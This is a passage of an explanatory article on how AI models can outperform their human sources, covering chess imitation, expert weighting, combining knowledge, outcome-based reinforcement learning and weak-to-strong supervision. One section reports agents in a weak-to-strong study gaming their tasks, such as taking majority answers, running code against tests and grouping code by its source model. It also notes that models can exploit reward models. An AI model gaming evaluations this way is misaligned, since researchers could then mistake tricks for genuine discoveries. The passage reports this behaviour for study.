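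Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model didn't improve. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 seem to make less varied mistakes. Their moves in common positions did vary less. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

The successor paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The first is to rely on whoever knows the subject. Suppose 90 laypeople share a false belief about tax law and ten accountants know better. If everyone writes about it once, the false belief outnumbers the truth 90 to 10. If each accountant writes about it 20 times, the truth outnumbers the false belief 200 to 90. The model can learn the truth without identifying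 the accountants, as long as people write more about what they understand.

The second way a model can outdo the people it learns from is by combining what different people know. One person may know which town a writer comes from, and another may know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts can name the river in the writer's home town, even though neither person could.

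Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on facts about fictional people and places. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This works because about 20 experts give the right answer to each question, while the other 80 make independent mistakes, so few of them give the same wrong answer. Real people, however, often read the same books and make the same mistakes. In the tests that combined knowledge, the experts wrote no false facts, which makes the task easier than learning from real text.

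Neither of these helps when all the demonstrators make the same mistake, because there is no expert to rely on and combining facts gives a wrong result if one is false.

### Training on outcomes that people can check

The rules of chess determine who won, so nobody has to judge individual moves. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed earlier champion chess programs. Their own models, trained by imitation, only reached the level of a club player. Developers can also use reinforcement learning for code that has to pass tests and for mathematics problems with known answers. The reward doesn't depend on how a person would have solved the problem, so a language model can use methods that no person has demonstrated, just as a robot rewarded for progress can take its own route.

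The success test has to be correct, though, and people usually write it. If the tests for a program that sorts names include only names without accents, a program that fails on accented names will pass. The test author's oversight is then part of the reward, and training does not push the model to correct it.

A model may also pass the test without doing the task. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another agent was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code against some tests and used the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* also describes an agent that grouped pieces of code by the model that had probably written them, because some models wrote correct code more often. The researchers had worked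 hard to make the tasks difficult to game, and they caught and disqualified these entries, but they could have mistaken a less obvious trick for a discovery and included it in the results.

Many important tasks have no such test. The effects of a housing policy may take decades to appear, and people may still disagree about whether they are good. Developers can instead use ratings, or a reward model that predicts them, but then the raters' limits affect training again. The model may also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay accurate while another model is trained to score highly on it.

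### Which robot-learning remedies carry over

Feasibility scores have no direct counterpart, because a language model can reproduce almost any text a person can write. The question is whether the text is right, and outside areas like mathematics and code no simulator can replay it to find out. Most of the other remedies have some equivalent:

| Remedy for robots | Equivalent for language models | How well it carries over |
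|---|---|---|
| Discard or give less weight to unsuitable demonstrations | Leave out labels that are probably wrong | Useful if the model's own opinion is good enough to identify them |
| Show demonstrators what the robot can do | Give raters critiques from other models, or split the task into simpler parts | Well, if raters can tell good help from bad |
| Lift the constraint for some demonstrators | Give some raters more time, better sources or expert help | Well, but only up to the ability of the best people available |
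| Remove impossible behaviours from the option set | Model what the person knew and could work out | Only for known limits, such as a document they never received |
| Rank demonstrations | Ask people which of two answers is better | Well, while people can recognise a better answer than they could write |
| Reward progress toward the goal | Reward results that people can check | Very well with a correct test, and badly without one |
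| Have people review the learner's new steps | Have people review unfamiliar reasoning or code | Poorly when nobody can follow it |

Lifting the constraint is probably the most underused of these. A developer could give half the raters five minutes per answer and the other half thirty minutes and access to sources. If the ratings differ, the quick raters probably missed something, so the developer should train on the slower ratings. If they agree, the rating may reflect a real preference or a mistake that more time doesn't correct. Having specialists rate some of the answers would help distinguish the two.

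Researchers can't run this comparison with raters who are more capable than every human, but they can study the problem with less capable raters. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children, who are about eight years old, supervise today's strongest models. Adults would know the right answers, so they could count how many of the children's mistakes a model copied. A model trained on human text may imitate these human mistakes much more easily than those of a small language model.
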